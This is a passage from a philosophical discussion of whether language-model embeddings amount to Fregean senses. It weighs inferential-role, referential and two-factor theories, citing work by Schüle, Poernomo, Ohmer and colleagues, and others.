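Schüle makes the most direct comparison between embeddings and senses, listing eight properties that Frege attributes to sense. For example, a word can have a sense without a reference, many people can share a sense, and the senses of a sentence's parts help to determine the sense of the whole. Schüle thinks model representations fit the list well. Schüle considers only one property contestable, that people need to know the language to grasp a sense, because we may deny that models have this competence.

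The list omits determining reference, the task where the class does worst. Schüle claims only to have found something with important similarities to Frege's notion. According to Schüle, a single vector represents something only together with the others. This agrees closely with the linear theorem, since no non-zero embedding is special in itself under the linear class. But if a sense consists entirely of relations to other senses, a change of corpus can affect every sense.

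Schüle also suggests that models treat words as if they always occurred in indirect speech, because model representations can refer directly only to other representations. Frege holds that a word in indirect speech, such as "Hesperus" in "Ann believes that Hesperus is bright", refers to its ordinary sense. But he distinguishes this from quotation, where a word refers to a word. A system that only relates words to words seems closer to quotation, which doesn't require grasping any senses.

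In Poernomo's formal theory, a sense is a way of completing a text whose beginning and end are already given. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote four continuations of the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Two were about a financial bank and two about a riverbank. Poernomo converted them into vectors with a text encoder and treated two continuations as connected if their cosine distance was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, the financial pair and the riverbank pair formed two separate groups. At 0.40 all four continuations were separate, and at 0.70 they formed a single group.

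Poernomo accepts this and makes every judgement of difference relative to a measuring instrument and its resolution. This is a reasonable way to study ambiguity. But the two readings of "bank" refer to different things, whereas Frege wanted to explain how names for the same thing can differ. Poernomo claims that one law covers both cases, but in this theory "reference" means the part of the text that is already given. The theory therefore doesn't include objects like Venus, which "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name.

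Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used Frege's distinction to design a test. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate questions, then checked whether it answered both versions the same way. Answers could be wrong but consistent, such as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German for the capital of Morocco. They found many inconsistencies, even for simple facts. However, they tested the June 2023 version of the model, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

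Inconsistent answers also don't always show a lack of understanding. Someone who understands both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can answer differently about each before learning that they name the same planet. Ohmer and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model produce the second version itself, since it should then treat the two versions as equivalent. They concede that they use "sense" loosely, because a paraphrase may have the same sense as the original.

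### The case for sense as inferential role

The case that language models capture sense is stronger if sense is sought in inferences rather than in single vectors. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites their examples of "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which we don't learn by perceiving instances. Text contains plenty of evidence about how such words relate to others.

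An inferential role can also explain Frege's puzzle. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" informs people because it lets them transfer what they know under one name to the other. We could test for this in a model with invented names, which it can't already know. Suppose a story says that islanders call the evening light Ota and the morning light Miru, and that a comet has hit Ota. We then ask, "Did the comet hit Miru?" Perhaps "no" is nine times as likely as "yes". Adding "Ota is Ota" to the story should barely change these odds, while adding "Ota is Miru" might reverse them.

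This test also gives the right result for spelling. If a story describes the colour of a door as red, adding "Colour is color" should not change the answer to "Is the color of the door red?" Any two equivalent models would give the same result. But we have to choose suitable questions, because "Colour is color" might well change the answer to a question about how Americans spell the word, and the equivalence class gives no basis for excluding that question.

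Belief reports provide another test, because someone can believe something about Yuri Gagarin without believing it about the first person in space. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) used such pairs of a name and a description in a classification task for GPT-2 and BERT. Success at such a task would show that a model's vectors contain information about when one expression can replace another, but not that the model itself had learned Frege's distinction, because a classifier can learn it from labelled examples.

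Baggio and Murphy offer a different defence of meaning without reference. They describe words as instructions to systems in the mind for thought, planning and reasoning. We can understand "The previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce their new mixtape" without connecting it to anything in the world. And if John and James are hunting each other, we may describe the same event as John chasing James athletically but not skilfully, and as James chasing John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they conclude that such descriptions reflect how people think, not just how the world is. But they deny that current language models have the cognitive systems that would carry out these instructions.

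In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the appeal to conceptual roles. Their point that a set of vectors has many possible interpretations also applies to roles, if a role is supposed to determine what a word is about.

### The case against sense without reference

Gareth Evans held that a name can't have a sense without a reference. If a sense is a way of thinking about an object, there has to be an object to think about. Frege's telescope analogy supports this, because without the moon there would be no image of it in the telescope.

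Frege himself seems to disagree. He says that "the least rapidly convergent series" has a sense but no reference, since for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. It also seems obvious that we can understand stories about Odysseus even if he never existed. But in Frege's theory the words "convergent" and "series" do refer, and we understand the whole phrase through them. The example therefore shows only that one expression can lack a reference in a language where others have one. The proposal about language models requires that every expression in a language could have a sense while none had a reference.

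This seems to be the strongest objection to calling the class a system of senses. Stevan Harnad's dictionary thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, illustrates it. Someone who knew no language and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could learn which strings of characters go with which others, but apparently not what any of them mean. A role theorist can reply that a dictionary contains far fewer relations than a large corpus, but it is unclear why adding more relations of the same kind would turn them into ways of presenting objects.

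The objection doesn't show that models' words lack reference. Koch explains reference by a name's history rather than its sense, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. If they are right, a model could use "Hesperus" to refer to Venus even if nothing in its vectors presents Venus. The name would then have reference without sense, the reverse of Schüle's proposal.

### Two-factor theories

A third option is to divide the tasks Frege gave to sense between an expression's role in a person's thinking and its relation to the world. Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Ned Block developed theories of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. On such theories, "water" plays the same role in the thinking of people on Earth and Twin Earth, but it refers to different substances because their surroundings differ.

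| Theory | Why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" informs | What determines reference | What the class could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege | The names differ in sense | The same senses | Some evidence of the difference |
| Inferential role alone | The names differ in role | Role, if anything does | The role, as far as text reveals it |
| Kripke on names | Speakers didn't know the names had one bearer | The names' history | Nothing |
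| Two-factor | The names differ in inner role | Causes or history | Part of the inner role |

The two-factor view fits the theorems better than Frege's does because it uses separate factors to account for a word's cognitive role and its reference, while Frege uses sense for both. The models trained on the texts of the two planets would share the inner factor and differ in the outer one. Grindrod makes the compatible point that externalism in general requires outside facts to help determine meaning, but a system's inner workings can still be relevant.

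Fodor and Lepore asked what would keep the two factors together. If the factors are independent, an expression could have the role of "Four is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "Water is wet". Putnam's permuted interpretations are mismatches of this kind, since "cat" keeps its role while its reference moves to cherries. A two-factor theorist can reply that causal facts rule out most of these combinations for actual speakers. That is plausible for people, because their experience of cats affects both what they infer about cats and what "cat" refers to. A text-only model gets its inner factor from text, and any connection it has with cats comes through the people who wrote that text.

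A model's inner factor also lacks perception and action, which Block allows an inner role to include. For a driver, part of the role of "red" is stopping at a red light. The role that next-token probabilities determine has only tokens as inputs and outputs. It also includes facts about spelling and style that wouldn't normally count as part of a word's meaning, so a two-factor theorist would have to remove some of what the class contains and add some things it lacks.

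Søgaard attributes both inferential and referential semantics to language models, and thinks that inner representations help to fix both. Colour terms may get their reference mainly from the way a model organises colours, and proper names mainly from chains of communication. On a two-factor theory, by contrast, even if a model organised the colours perfectly, that would leave open what "red" refers to.
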